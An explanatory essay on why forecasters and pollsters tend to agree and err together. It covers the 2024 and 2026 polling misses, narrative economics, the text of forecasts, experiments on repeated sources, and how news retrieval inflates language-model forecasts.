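The spread was a poor guide to this shared error. It was nearly the same in 2016 and 2020, although the shared errors differed by half, and the polls agreed most closely in the year with the smallest shared error of the three.

In the five national elections from 2016 to 2024, the shared errors were 3.1, 0.1, 4.6, 0.6 and 2.7 points, ignoring direction, for a typical size (root mean square) of about 2.8. With a spread of 2.3 points between polls, this implies a correlation of roughly 0.6 between two polls' errors, so 50 polls of a swing state count as about 1.7 independent ones. A single poll would typically be off by 3.6 points, and the average of all 50 by 2.8.

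With a spread of 3.5 points, as in 2016, the average of 50 polls would still be off by about 2.8 points. Weighting therefore mostly removes noise that averaging would have removed anyway, so it makes individual polls more accurate but leaves the average about as accurate as before, unless it also changes the shared error.

After the election, Silver Bulletin's *So, how did the polls do in 2024?* still accused pollsters of herding and attributed part of the polls' low average error to it. It added that herding can help individual firms while reducing the benefit of averaging. Da and Huang found the same trade-off on Estimize. But a pollster who ignores the crowd isn't necessarily right. Ann Selzer, whom the site named as the exception to pollsters' reluctance to publish outliers, had Harris ahead in Iowa, which Trump won by 13 points. Her firm had the largest average error of any that published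 at least five polls in that cycle.

### The 2026 midterms

The same pattern appeared two years later, but the polls erred in the other direction. A few days before the November 2026 midterm elections, The Washington Post reported that 13 of 27 races it examined, including the Senate races in Maine and Texas, had less variation among polls than it would normally expect. Political Wire's *The Polls Have Been Unusually Similar* (2026) quotes the article, which gave weighting to the 2024 vote as one possible reason.

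Democrats then did much better than the polls had indicated. Keeter (2026), in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, concluded that the polls had the direction right but generally understated the Democrats' advantage. Stevenson (2026), in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*, lists two races in which the polls had the wrong leader, the Texas governor's race and South Carolina's Senate race.

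*The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) put the average miss at 3.5 points, compared with a typical 2.8 since 1998. Democrats beat their polls in 18 of 22 Senate races. If the polls in different states had erred independently, one party or the other would do that well only about 1 time in 230. The polls missed by about 9 points in the Texas Senate race, one of the races where the Post had found too little variation. But one race can't show that tight clustering goes with large errors. That would require comparing the 13 clustered races with the other 14.

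Morris, who runs a polling newsletter and its surveys, blames the pollsters' likely-voter models, their methods for deciding which respondents will vote. The models that relied most on past voting seem to have done worst. He has a stake in the question, since his own final poll had Democrats ahead by 12 points in the national House vote and they were on track to win it by about 14. But his data support him. Among his respondents who said they would definitely vote, more recalled voting for Harris than for Trump in 2024, by 5.2 points, and a large survey of the actual electorate found a gap of about 5.

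His figures can also be used to approximate the working test by holding the interviews fixed and changing only the turnout assumption. Among people in his final poll who were sure to vote, Harris voters backed Democrats by 97% to 2%, and Trump voters backed Republicans by 89% to 9%. If those two groups turned out in the proportions of 2024, when Trump won by 1.5 points, Democrats would lead among them by about 6 points. If Harris voters outnumbered Trump voters by 5 points, as they did in 2026, the lead would be about 12. People who had skipped 2024 would add to both figures. About half of the 12-point lead therefore depends on the pollster's turnout assumption.

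That assumption doesn't explain why anything happens, so it is not quite a narrative, but polls that share it will agree with one another and miss in the same way. Pasek and colleagues had warned that forcing a sample to match the last electorate can make a poll less responsive to real change. In 2024 the polls underestimated turnout in counties that had backed Trump, and in 2026 too many pollsters seem to have expected Trump's voters to come back.

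The assumption was attractive because pollsters had underestimated Trump three times and had reason to suspect any sample with a lot of Democrats in it. Keeter notes that Democratic supporters were more likely to take surveys in 2026. But they were also more likely to vote, and a pollster who weights such a sample back to 2024 removes that real enthusiasm along with the overrepresentation. Rothschild raises the possibility that pollsters' fixes for their earlier errors helped cause the new one.

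The pollster AtlasIntel ended up outside the cluster. It had Democrats ahead by 14.1 points, very close to the result, while the final average of national polls had them ahead by 8.9.

Morris also saw the problem coming. He wrote in September that the polls might be underestimating Democrats, based on how pollsters were adjusting their samples. He could not have inferred the direction of the error from how closely the polls agreed. In early October, The Washington Post was still asking whether the polls were underestimating Republicans, according to Political Wire's *Are Midterm Polls Underestimating Republicans?* (2026).

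## How can a story's influence on forecasts be measured?

The pollsters' turnout assumption was a number, so anyone with the interviews could replace it and recalculate the result. A story about why the economy will shrink is harder to remove from a forecast, because forecasters rarely write down what they would have predicted without it. Researchers have mostly looked for signs of a story's influence in forecasters' errors and in the text they publish with their numbers. A few have changed the story while keeping the facts fixed.

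### What a story is supposed to do

The economist Robert Shiller brought the subject into the mainstream with "Narrative Economics", his 2017 presidential address to the American Economic Association. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (Matera, 2025) summarizes his claim that compelling stories spread between people much as diseases do, and change what they expect and how they behave. A story could therefore lower growth as well as growth forecasts. If enough companies hear that a recession is coming and stop hiring, the forecasters who believed the story will turn out to be right, and their forecast errors won't show its influence.

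*Conviction Narrative Theory* (Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett, 2022) focuses more on how a single person reasons under "radical uncertainty", when nobody can list the possible outcomes or assign probabilities to them. People then choose the story that feels right as an explanation of the data, use it to imagine what will happen, and act on how they feel about that future. For example, officials who see a new virus as a kind of flu will expect a different future from officials who see it as a plague, even if both groups have the same case numbers. People also use the story to justify themselves and persuade others.

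This would mean that forecasters on a panel who never speak to one another can still agree because the same story feels right to each of them. On Shiller's account, agreement would grow mainly as the story passes between people.

The theory is about choices, though, and a recession survey asks for the kind of probability that Johnson and colleagues doubt people can assign. They think stories often let people decide sensibly when calculation is impossible, so they don't regard stories as a defect. In *Narratives, probabilities, and the currency of thought* (2023), they answered thirteen objections from other researchers. Most of these researchers agreed that narratives are central to decisions, but they disagreed widely about what radical uncertainty is.

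The main objection to measuring a story's influence is that the story may only report the evidence. An economist who writes that falling job openings will raise unemployment is describing data, and her forecast might be the same if she had never written that explanation. *Do Sell-side Analyst Reports Have Investment Value?* (Lv, 2025) found that the text of 1.2 million reports by stock analysts helped predict share returns over the next year, beyond what the analysts' own numbers predicted. So finding that gloomy stories go with gloomy forecasts doesn't show that the stories influenced the forecasts, because bad data would produce both.

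### Errors the forecaster could have avoided

One approach is to look for errors that a forecaster could have predicted. If her growth forecasts usually turn out too low after she has raised them, she should have raised them further. Researchers test for this by collecting many forecasts and fitting the equation:

outcome − forecast = a + b × (forecast − previous forecast) + noise

Suppose a forecaster raises her growth forecast by 1 point. If b is 0.5, growth will on average come in half a point above her new forecast, so she underreacted to the news. If b is −0.3, growth will on average come in 0.3 points below it, so she overreacted. If b is zero, her revisions were about the right size.

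In *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (2010, journal version 2015), Coibion and Gorodnichenko applied this test to consensus forecasts in the US and other countries. They found that b was generally positive, so the consensus moves too little when news arrives. In February 2023, for example, the Philadelphia Fed's panel raised its growth forecast for the year by far too little.

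Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues also ran the test on individual forecasters in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2018, published in a journal in 2020). They used forecasts of 16 variables, such as GDP, unemployment and interest rates, from the Philadelphia Fed's survey and the Blue Chip survey of financial institutions. For most variables, b was positive for the consensus, which indicates underreaction, but negative for individuals, which indicates overreaction.

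This is possible because each forecaster reacts only to her own information. Suppose everyone expects growth of 2.0%, and actual growth typically differs from that by 1 point. Each forecaster then receives a private signal of growth that is also typically off by 1 point, so her best forecast is halfway between 2.0% and her signal. If growth is going to be 3.0%, the signals average 3.0% and the consensus moves to 2.5%, which is half a point too low though nobody has made a mistake. If forecasters overreact and move 70% of the way to their signals, the consensus reaches 2.7%, which is still too low.

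| How far each forecaster moves towards her signal | b for individuals | b for the consensus, separate signals | b for the consensus, one shared signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (too little) | 0.67 | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| 50% (best) | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 70% (too much) | −0.29 | 0.43 | −0.29 |

The last column shows what happens if everyone receives the same signal, with the same error. The errors no longer cancel, so if forecasters overreact to a piece of news, the consensus does too. The consensus usually underreacts, so economists don't seem to regularly overreact to news as a group.

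But a shared story can also cause underreaction, as the recession story of 2022 may have done by making good news easy to discount. Stories can therefore push b in either direction. A story that lowers every forecast by the same amount, before and after each revision, changes a, the average error, but not b.

A negative b for individuals can have causes other than a story. Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* (2024), also found that individual forecasters revise too much, and they list strategic exaggeration, overconfidence and noise among the explanations. Noise alone can make b negative. If the forecasters in the example move exactly halfway to their signals but their reports contain random errors of about half a point, b is −0.33, slightly more negative than for those who move 70% of the way.

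Broer and Kohlhas looked at how inflation forecasters used public information, such as the previous consensus and changes in unemployment. The forecasters overreacted to some of it and underreacted to the rest, which a general tendency to overreact can't explain. Broer and Kohlhas think that forecasters overrate their own information and underrate other people's, and so misread any public figure that reflects what others know.

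Researchers also disagree about how individuals respond to new information. In a Boston Fed paper, Fuhrer studied individual answers to the Philadelphia Fed's survey, a European survey of professionals and a survey of American consumers, and concluded that people significantly underreact.

A nonzero b for an individual does show that the number she reported was not the best she could have given with what she knew. A nonzero b for the consensus doesn't show even that, since in the example it is 1 when every forecaster makes the best use of what she knows. According to *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, Coibion and Gorodnichenko thought their findings were "unlikely to be driven by departures from rationality" and attributed them to forecasters' limited information.

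### Words that predict the error

If stories influence forecasts, the words that forecasters write alongside their numbers ought to help explain their errors. *The Power of Narrative Sentiment in Economic Forecasts* (Sharpe, Sinha and Hollrah, 2019) tested this on the Greenbook, which the Federal Reserve's staff wrote before each meeting of its interest-rate committee. Each Greenbook contained a numerical forecast and a text explaining it, and the Fed kept the document secret for five years.

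Sharpe and colleagues scored the tone of every Greenbook from 1970 to 2009. They counted 231 positive words, such as "enhance", and 102 negative words, such as "gloomy", and gave rarer words more weight. They also calculated a smoothed version of the score to reduce the effect of differences in staff members' writing styles and of comments on small revisions.

When the text was more upbeat, growth tended to be higher than the staff's forecast and unemployment lower. The raw tone score explained only 3 to 4% of the variation in growth errors. The smoothed score explained 12% of the variation in year-ahead errors for growth and 14% for unemployment. Even at 12%, knowing the tone would shrink the typical growth error by only about 6%. Tone didn't predict whether inflation would be above or below the forecast.

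The effect was stronger when the outlook was poor. When the staff expected growth below 2.5% over the next year, their forecast had almost no relationship with the growth that followed. Adding the smoothed tone raised the share of variation explained from about zero to 31%.

Growth tended to beat the forecast when the text was upbeat, so the text contained correct information that the staff hadn't fully put into the number. By this measure, the stories had too little influence on the forecasts. If upbeat stories had made the staff too optimistic, growth would have tended to fall short of the forecast.

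One possible reason is that the staff used the text to describe dangers and the number to give the most likely outcome. Tone was most informative about very bad outcomes, which fits this explanation. Another is that news reached the text sooner than the number. Sharpe and colleagues tested this by controlling for the staff's latest forecast revision, a sign of recent news, and the results for growth did not change.

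Tone also predicted errors in the Blue Chip consensus, even though those forecasters hadn't read the Greenbook. When they expected weak growth, adding the Fed's smoothed tone raised the share of variation explained from 1% to 33%. The staff's numbers and the private consensus were therefore missing some of the same information, and comparing the two would not have revealed the omission.

Something similar happened before the 2008 financial crisis, according to a study by Stekler and Symington that Foltas (2025) describes in *Inefficient forecast narratives*. They studied the minutes of the Fed's policy committee and found that throughout 2007 it correctly judged the risks from falling house prices and unstable markets, but failed to forecast the recession and was late to recognize it.

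Word counts are a crude measure of a story. Sharpe and colleagues also scored the Greenbooks with another popular word list, designed for company accounts, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.16. Tone scores also don't capture the forecaster's reasoning. Two economists can be equally optimistic, one because of tax cuts and the other because of exports, and be wrong in different ways.

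Foltas tried to capture more of the content of forecasters' reports. The study covers 412 forecasts of the next year's growth in German consumer spending, which research institutes published between 1998 and 2021. Foltas split the accompanying reports into about 19,300 paragraphs, replaced all dates and figures with placeholders, and trained a language model called BERT to predict from each paragraph whether the forecast would prove too high or too low.

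About 72% of the forecasts were too high, so a model that always predicted "too high" would usually have been right. Foltas therefore used a correlation measure on which such a model would score zero. The correlation between predicted and actual direction was highly significant but modest. It was substantially higher for the 12.8% of paragraphs for which the model's confidence was at least 85%.

Foltas then read 150 of those paragraphs to find out what they had in common. Paragraphs from forecasts that proved too low often mentioned rising employment, higher wages and benefits, low inflation or tax cuts, while those from forecasts that proved too high mentioned the opposite. Forecasters seemed to underestimate these factors most when they mainly affected low-income households. As with the Greenbook, the numerical forecasts didn't go far enough in the direction the text correctly indicated.

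The German result may be weaker than its sample of 19,300 paragraphs suggests. The forecasts cover only about 24 years, and institutes forecasting the same year were predicting the same outcome. Foltas set aside 30% of the paragraphs for testing. If paragraphs about one year were in both the training and test sets, the model could have learned to recognize that year, for example from mentions of the pandemic, and to associate it with the direction of the forecast errors.

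Text that predicts forecast errors shows that the forecasters had useful information they didn't fully use in their numbers. It doesn't show that a story distorted the numbers, and in both of these studies the numbers would have been more accurate if they had matched the text more closely.

### The reasons analysts give

Stock analysts publish long reports to justify their forecasts, and language models have made it practical to read these reports in bulk. In *Mental Models and Financial Forecasts*, Bastianello, Décaire and Guenzel (2025) extracted the reasoning from 2.1 million reports, nearly all those available. For each report, they recorded which topics the analyst discussed, how positive the discussion was, what period it concerned, and how the analyst used it to set a target share price. *Notes from behavior seminar at Booth* reproduces the paper's abstract.

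According to Wu (2025), in *Discussion of "Mental Models and Financial Forecasts"*, analysts used only about 18 of 139 possible topics and tended to keep to the same ones. Differences in topics explained more of their disagreement about share prices than differences in how they did the valuation. They overreacted to topics about the company and underreacted to topics about the wider economy.

These habits could lead analysts to make the same mistakes. Wu notes that they spent more than half of their discussion on the next one to three years and less than 5% on the distant future, which accounts for most of a share's value. Analysts who all leave out the same topic will all miss news about it. In a later talk, *Discussion of "Analysts' Belief Formation in Their Own Words"*, Wu (2026) adds that the topics analysts omitted predicted their forecast errors in Bastianello, Décaire and Guenzel's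 data.

*Analysts' Belief Formation in Their Own Words* (Ke, 2024) comes closer to testing whether analysts who share reasoning also share errors. Ke matched more than 1.1 million reports with the analysts' earnings forecasts and used a language model to separate statements of fact from opinions about what would happen. When two analysts differed more in the facts they stated or in their opinions, their short-term forecasts were further apart.

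When two analysts forecast the same company's earnings, the difference between their errors equals the difference between their forecasts. If one predicts $1.00 a share, the other predicts $1.04 and the company earns $0.90, their errors are 10 and 14 cents, which are also 4 cents apart. Ke's result therefore implies that analysts who reason alike have similar errors. It doesn't imply that those errors are large, because both analysts could be nearly right.

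The result for opinions is more useful for detecting stories. If only the facts had mattered, similar evidence could explain similar forecasts. Ke concluded that differences in interpretation also contribute to disagreement, which suggests that a shared interpretation contributes to agreement. But the result is a correlation, and an analyst's opinions may reflect facts that she left out of the report.

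Ke also used the text to identify which kinds of information analysts misjudge. He estimated how much of each forecast revision the text on a given topic could explain, then ran the error-on-revision test on that part alone. In short-term forecasts, analysts underreacted to almost every topic. In long-term forecasts, they overreacted to information about business operations, management and the wider economy, which they mostly describe in words. Their overreaction to profitability was small and not statistically significant. Ke suggests that people overreact to information presented as a story rather than a statistic.

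Ke's finding on the wider economy differs from that of Bastianello, Décaire and Guenzel, who found underreaction, but they studied share price targets and Ke studied earnings. Wu also points out that Ke's method starts from the topics that move analysts' forecasts, so it will miss any that affect earnings but not the forecasts.

These studies assume that the published reasons are the real ones. US rules require reports to reflect analysts' true opinions, but analysts also write to impress clients. Ke cites a magazine survey in which investors ranked written reports fifth among the things they consider when voting for the best analysts, and earnings forecasts twelfth. Forecasters also write some explanations after they have made the forecast. The Fed's staff worked on the Greenbook's forecast and text together over about two weeks, but usually finished the text a day or two after settling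 the forecast.

### Changing the story and keeping the facts

Matera came closer to the working test with a study of earnings calls, in which company executives present their annual results to analysts. Executives can't give the same presentation twice in different tones, so Matera used a language model to rewrite their remarks to sound, for example, more optimistic or more uncertain, without changing any of the figures.

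Matera had already trained one model to predict analysts' earnings forecasts from the words of a call, and another to predict the company's actual earnings. Comparing the two models' predictions for the original and rewritten versions shows how much a change of tone usually moves analysts and how much it should move them. For a share that costs $100, the average effects were:

| Change to the executives' remarks | Predicted change in analysts' forecasts | Predicted change in actual earnings |
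|---|---|---|
| More optimistic | +35 cents | +26 cents |
| More uncertain | −9 cents | −41 cents |

This answers much of the objection that stories only report the evidence. Companies with optimistic executives do tend to report better earnings later, so analysts should give their tone some weight. That justifies 26 of the 35 cents, and the other 9 are overreaction. Analysts barely responded to talk of uncertainty, although it was a much stronger warning.

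No analyst heard the rewritten calls, however. The 35 cents is a prediction of how analysts would respond, based on how they responded to real calls. In those calls, an optimistic tone may have come with good news that the model didn't fully capture. *Narrative Forecasts* (Chen, Montone and colleagues, 2026) found that executives' tone predicts how analysts revise their forecasts, but that result could also reflect news that came with the tone.

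In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) asked 1,500 online participants to estimate what percentage of analysts had rated an imaginary company positively. All percentages were equally likely at the start, so a participant who knew nothing else should answer 50. Participants then saw one analyst's rating, positive or negative. For half the companies, the rating came with a short story explaining it, such as a glowing account of the company's leaders.

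Participants knew that the verdict might be about a different company. After participants gave a first estimate, the researchers told them whether it was. If it was, the verdict and the story were irrelevant, and the estimate should have gone back to 50. To encourage accuracy, the researchers gave one participant in ten a chance to win $30, and that chance was higher the closer their estimate was to the truth.

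After a worthless verdict without a story, estimates stayed 1.3 points from 50 in the direction of the verdict. With a story, they stayed 4.2 points away. Neither verdict provided any evidence, so the difference of about 3 points comes entirely from the story. A single good verdict that really was about the company would justify moving from 50 to about 67. People who heard a false story kept about a quarter of that movement.

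A 4-point shift is small for one person, but it could matter a lot for a panel whose members have all heard the same story. If 100 forecasters independently misjudge a probability by about 20 points each, their average is typically off by 2 points. A false story that shifts all their forecasts by 4 points would then be the larger source of error.

The effect didn't depend on people missing the correction. In one version, the researchers told participants beforehand that the information was about another company. Stories still moved their estimates by 3.5 points, compared with 0.5 for a verdict alone. In another version, participants had to confirm that they had read the correction, and the effect was at least as large.

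Musolff and colleagues think that a story changes a person's starting point by bringing similar companies to mind. Someone who learns that the story is false can take back what she concluded from it, but not the change in her starting point. When participants described the companies aloud, the emotion in their voices followed the direction of the false story about twice as strongly as that of a false verdict alone.

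Whether the story takes a side seems to matter. When the researchers replaced the stories with more neutral ones, the difference between verdicts with and without a story fell to 0.9 points, which could easily be chance.

The participants in Musolff and colleagues' experiment weren't professional forecasters, and the companies were imaginary. The researchers distinguish the stories they studied, which are accounts of particular events that people use as data, from narratives, which affect how people interpret data. The belief that fast disinflation always leads to job losses is a narrative, and the experiment didn't test whether people can set aside such a narrative.

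The experiment suggests that asking forecasters whether a story influenced them would be unreliable. About a third of the false story's effect came from participants who said it hadn't influenced them. Most of the effect came from participants who said it had, so knowing about the influence wasn't enough to correct for it. Participants were also more confident in their estimates after a false story than after a false verdict alone, although those estimates were further from the correct answer.

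## Do people and language models mistake repetition for evidence?

Participants in Musolff and colleagues' experiment read each false story once, but in 2022 economists and their readers saw the recession story repeatedly, in banks' research notes, press polls and news articles that often drew on one another. A source that only repeats another adds little evidence. Psychologists have tested whether people take this into account, and a few researchers have recently run comparable tests on language models, the AI systems that can now read news and make forecasts.

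### One expert cited four times

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, asked 240 people in the US to read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. Another group read the same articles, except that all four optimistic ones cited the same expert. A comparison group read only one optimistic article and one pessimistic one. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the economy would keep improving.

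The comparison group's average rating was about 57. The average was 13 points higher when four articles cited the same expert and 15 points higher when they cited four separate experts. The 2-point difference could easily be chance. Readers who count experts should rate the repeated expert's side much the same as the comparison group did, because there is still one expert on each side.

Yousif and colleagues then tried to rule out other explanations. Readers might think that an expert chosen by four journalists is unusually good, so the next experiment used essays about a Swedish tax proposal written by students with no expertise of their own. All the favorable essays also contained the same six facts. In another experiment, participants had to identify the experts they had read about and only then gave a rating.

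Another experiment first asked people whether they would find articles more believable if each cited its own source or if all cited the same one. Half chose separate sources, a third said it made no difference, and 16% preferred the single source. The table shows how much each kind of agreement raised ratings above the comparison group's.

| Experiment | Four separate sources | One source cited four times |
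|---|---|---|
| Japan's economy | +15 points | +13 points |
| Swedish tax proposal, student essays | +12 | +11 |
| Japan's economy, sources recalled first | +14 | +11 |
| Japan's economy, only people who had said separate sources were more believable | +20 | +14 |
| A bear on a school campus | +23 | +4 |

Over the first three experiments, the repeated source raised belief about 85% as much as four separate ones did. Yousif and colleagues concluded that even people who know that separate sources are better fall for the illusion. The evidence for that is weaker because the comparison in the fourth row includes only about 80 people, so the true gap could be anywhere from a slight advantage for the repeated expert to about 15 points in favor of the separate ones. These people may well have applied part of what they knew.

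In the bear experiment, by contrast, readers gave little weight to repetition when four articles traced back to one student's account of whether a bear had been on campus. So people can recognize when several reports rest on one witness. They seem to have much more trouble with claims inferred from data, such as economic forecasts.

### What readers assume about experts

Readers may not see four economists as four separate sources. Anyone who forecasts Japan's growth presumably looks at the same official figures, as the Philadelphia Fed's panelists did in 2022. Readers who make this assumption are right to give the second, third and fourth economists only a little extra weight.

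Saoirse Connor Desai and colleagues at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney tested this explanation by repeating the tax policy experiment but telling some readers that the separate sources had used different data and methods. Those readers found the separate sources more convincing than the repeated one, according to UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022).

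They also showed 200 people mock Twitter posts about an election in a fictional country. Four posts predicted that one candidate would win, and a fifth favored a rival. The four agreeing posts cited either four different polling companies or a single one. People trusted four polls more than one poll posted four times when they understood that the pollsters had gathered their data separately. The result held with 365 more participants and didn't depend on whether the posts came from news outlets or individuals.

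The repeated poll still carried more weight than it should have. Assumptions about shared data explain why readers give four separate economists so little extra trust, but not why they trust one economist more when she is quoted four times. Connor Desai suggests two possible reasons. Repetition may make a claim familiar, and familiar claims feel true. Or readers may infer, reasonably up to a point, that many outlets quote the same expert because she is the best one available.

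People sometimes fail to discount repeated evidence even when its source is clearly labeled. Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2022), in *Source independence affects argument persuasiveness when the relevance is clear*, showed people four posts about each of 12 real claims, such as whether narcissists are more politically engaged. Each poster gave an opinion and shared a news report. In one version the four reports came from different outlets and described different studies or experts, and in the other all four posters shared the same report. The 111 participants moved towards the posters' view equally far in both versions. The same was true of another 109 people, who saw four posts written by a single person.

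People gave more weight to separate sources only when the posters discussed the evidence and made clear that it had shaped their opinions. Alister and colleagues suspect that people otherwise assumed the posters were sharing links they had not read. A press poll of economists gives readers even less information, because it usually reports the forecasts without showing which evidence each economist relied on.

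People also differ in how much weight they give to separate sources. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* (2025), 78 American adults each judged 60 real claims. Almost all of them moved towards whatever the posters agreed on, and they moved further when the claim seemed like something a person could find out. Most ignored whether the posters had used separate sources. Only 23% consistently gave more weight to posters who had, according to a later paper by some of the same researchers.

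### Where repetition stops working

That later paper, *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, 2025), points out that earlier experiments had shown people only three or four agreeing sources, whereas social media users may see a claim far more often. Participants first read one post in favor of genetically modified crops and one against. They then read three batches of three posts, all in favor, and after each batch rated how much they agreed that the crops were a good idea. Every post cited a new expert for one group, while all the favorable posts cited the same expert for the other.

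After the first batch, ratings had risen about equally in both groups. They then kept rising for the group that saw new experts and leveled off for the group that saw the same one. A second experiment, in which the posts opposed the crops, gave the same pattern.

This is a milder failure than the one Yousif and colleagues described. Ideally, readers would stop updating their beliefs after the first post from an expert who has nothing new to add, but these readers stopped after about the fourth. The study covered only one topic, on which most people have no firm opinion. Connor Desai and colleagues also excluded 35 of their 313 participants for failing memory checks about the posts and experts, so the results come from fairly attentive readers.

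A reader who meets a claim over weeks may not remember who made it. Pillai and Fazio, in *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One* (2024), tested something closer to this situation in three experiments with 718 people. In the first, participants saw 72 news headlines in random order and rated how interesting each was. Some stories appeared three times in the same words, and others three times in different outlets' wording. Participants then judged whether these stories and some new ones were true. In the second, the wording stayed the same, but either one social media user or several shared the headline.

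Repetition raised belief every time, by about the same amount whether or not the wording varied and whether one person or several had shared the headline. Pillai and Fazio think that repetition makes an idea easier to process and that people take this ease as a sign of truth. If so, someone who heard throughout 2022 that a recession was coming would have grown more confident of it without weighing the reports as evidence. Pointing out that the reports shared a source might therefore not undo the effect.

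### Confidence follows agreement

People who combine the opinions of several advisers face the same problem as the readers in these studies, but in a more formal setting. Budescu and Yu (2007), in *Aggregation of Opinions Based on Correlated Cues and Advisors*, gave people probabilities from several advisers. They varied how well the advisers' information predicted the event and how strongly the pieces of information correlated with one another. They expected people to be less confident when the advisers' information overlapped.

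Across three studies, that overlap made no difference to people's confidence. The best predictors of their confidence were how predictable they thought the event was, how closely the advisers agreed, and how confident the advisers said they were. Budescu and Yu explain this as "system neglect", in which people respond to the signals in front of them and neglect the process that produced them.

When forecasters rely on overlapping information, their forecasts are closer together but their average is less accurate. People who become more confident when forecasters agree will therefore tend to be most confident in the least accurate panels.

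People do notice that sources overlap if someone asks them about it. Strittmatter, Pilditch and Lagnado (2024), in *Reasoning about (In)Dependent Evidence*, gave 80 people a medical case and a criminal one. In the medical case, a patient has a 10% chance of having a malignant tumor, and two doctors each report that she has one. The senior doctor is right 95% of the time and the novice 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a tumor is 89% if the two work separately and 68% if the novice copied the senior's report.

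Participants correctly said that the second doctor's report depended more on the first when the second doctor had read it. But their estimates of the chance of a tumor did not differ significantly between the two cases. Strittmatter and colleagues also asked how often the second doctor would err after reading a correct or an incorrect report, and those answers didn't imply any discount for the second report either. So participants knew that one report had influenced the other, but they seem not to have worked out how that influence changed the second doctor's chance of being wrong.

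Experiments with simpler materials have given mixed results. Xie and Hayes (2022) asked people which of two urns was more likely to be the source of the evidence that several informants reported. Some informants relied only on their own observations, while others also took account of earlier informants, much like economists in an information cascade. In the first two of the three experiments, people generally updated their beliefs by about the same amount in both cases. By contrast, in *Belief revision in a micro-social network*, which used a political scenario, people gave less weight to acquaintances who relied on the same source, though they also treated anything they heard from others as much weaker evidence than their own experience.

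Inferring accuracy from agreement is often sensible, and people can sometimes tell when it isn't. In six experiments with 1,197 British participants, Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025), in *How wise is the crowd*, found that people took informants who agreed to be more accurate and more competent, even when they knew nothing else about them. Participants gave agreement less weight mainly when they could see a reason to distrust it, such as a systematic bias among the informants. A shared story is such a bias, but readers of a forecast rarely learn that the forecasters have one.

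### Giving language models more news

Language models that forecast usually begin by searching for news, and a search often returns many reports of the same event. If a model treats each report as separate evidence, its forecast will move too far.

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, tested how models respond as news accumulates, using 1,613 pairs of a question and a news item. The questions came from Metaculus, a website that collects people's forecasts and publishes a running group forecast. A model estimated the event's probability twice, once on the day the question opened and again on the date of the news item, when it was also given the item. The researchers compared the change in the model's estimate with the change in the human forecast rather than with the final outcome, because one outcome can't show whether a probability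 was sensible.

Three models received either only the latest news item or every item so far in order. They had 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The parameter count is a rough measure of a model's size. The table shows how often each model's forecast matched the direction of the human one (up, down or unchanged).

| Model and task | Latest item only | All items so far |
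|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, change in stated probability | 25.3% | 25.5% |
| 7 billion, change in stated probability | 35.3% | 32.4% |
| 8 billion, change in stated probability | 33.6% | 30.1% |
| 8 billion, asked directly which way to move | 49.2% | 43.9% |

Random guessing among the three directions would be right a third of the time, and the drops in the middle rows start from roughly that level. The last row is better evidence because the largest model did clearly better than guessing when Yuan and colleagues asked it directly whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all. Giving it the full history lowered its accuracy by about 5 points.

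The extra items also seem to have made the models more likely to answer "up". When asked directly, the 7-billion-parameter model wrongly answered "up" in 221 cases where the human forecast had not moved, and with all the news it did so in 278. Yuan and colleagues think the models gave old and new items equal weight or lost track in the longer text.

The experiment doesn't show that repetition was the cause, since the earlier items could contain new facts as well as old ones, and some may have been out of date. The human forecast is also a questionable standard, because if the people on Metaculus had based their forecasts on a story, a model that relied on the same story would have scored well.

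### More articles, higher forecasts

*The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) examines how forecasts vary with the number of news articles a system retrieves. It ran forecasting systems on 500 resolved questions, 15% of which had resolved yes. For each question, a system searched 17.4 million news articles for those published in the 60 days before the forecast date. It kept the ones it rated relevant, summarized them and took the median of five forecasts. The average forecast was 0.20 when the system had no articles to use and 0.46 when it had three to five.

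That comparison mixes two effects, because events that attract more coverage may also be more likely. Lu and Zhang also ran a fairer test, giving the models all 500 questions with and without news. They report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. The last column shows the chance that a system's forecast was higher for a randomly chosen question that resolved yes than for a randomly chosen one that resolved no.

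| System | Average forecast | Brier score | Ranks yes above no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters, no news | 0.33 | 0.159 | 71% |
| Qwen with news | 0.49 | 0.250 | 72% |
| Qwen with news and a more cautious setup | 0.39 | 0.184 | 74% |
| Hermes, 8 billion parameters, no news | 0.42 | 0.192 | 72% |
| Hermes with news | 0.48 | 0.226 | 75% |

With news, both models became slightly better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, but their Brier scores got worse because nearly all their forecasts were already too high and the news raised them further. Answering 15% to every question would have scored 0.127, better than any of these systems, and prediction markets and forecasting sites scored 0.074. The cautious setup told Qwen to consider how often such events happen and to discount speculation, and it kept at most five articles. This halved the harm to the average forecast.

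The Brier score equals the square of the average overshoot plus a remainder, so we can calculate how much of the error comes from overshooting. Qwen's forecasts with news were 0.34 too high on average, which accounts for about 0.116 of its score of 0.250. Lowering all of them by 0.34 would bring the score to about 0.134. Correcting its forecasts without news in the same way gives 0.127. For Hermes, the corrected scores are about 0.117 with news and 0.119 without. So the news changed these scores mostly by raising the forecasts overall.

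One likely reason is that newspapers report what might happen. A newspaper will report a possible merger but is unlikely to report that two companies have no plans to merge. Almost any article about a question therefore makes the event sound more likely.

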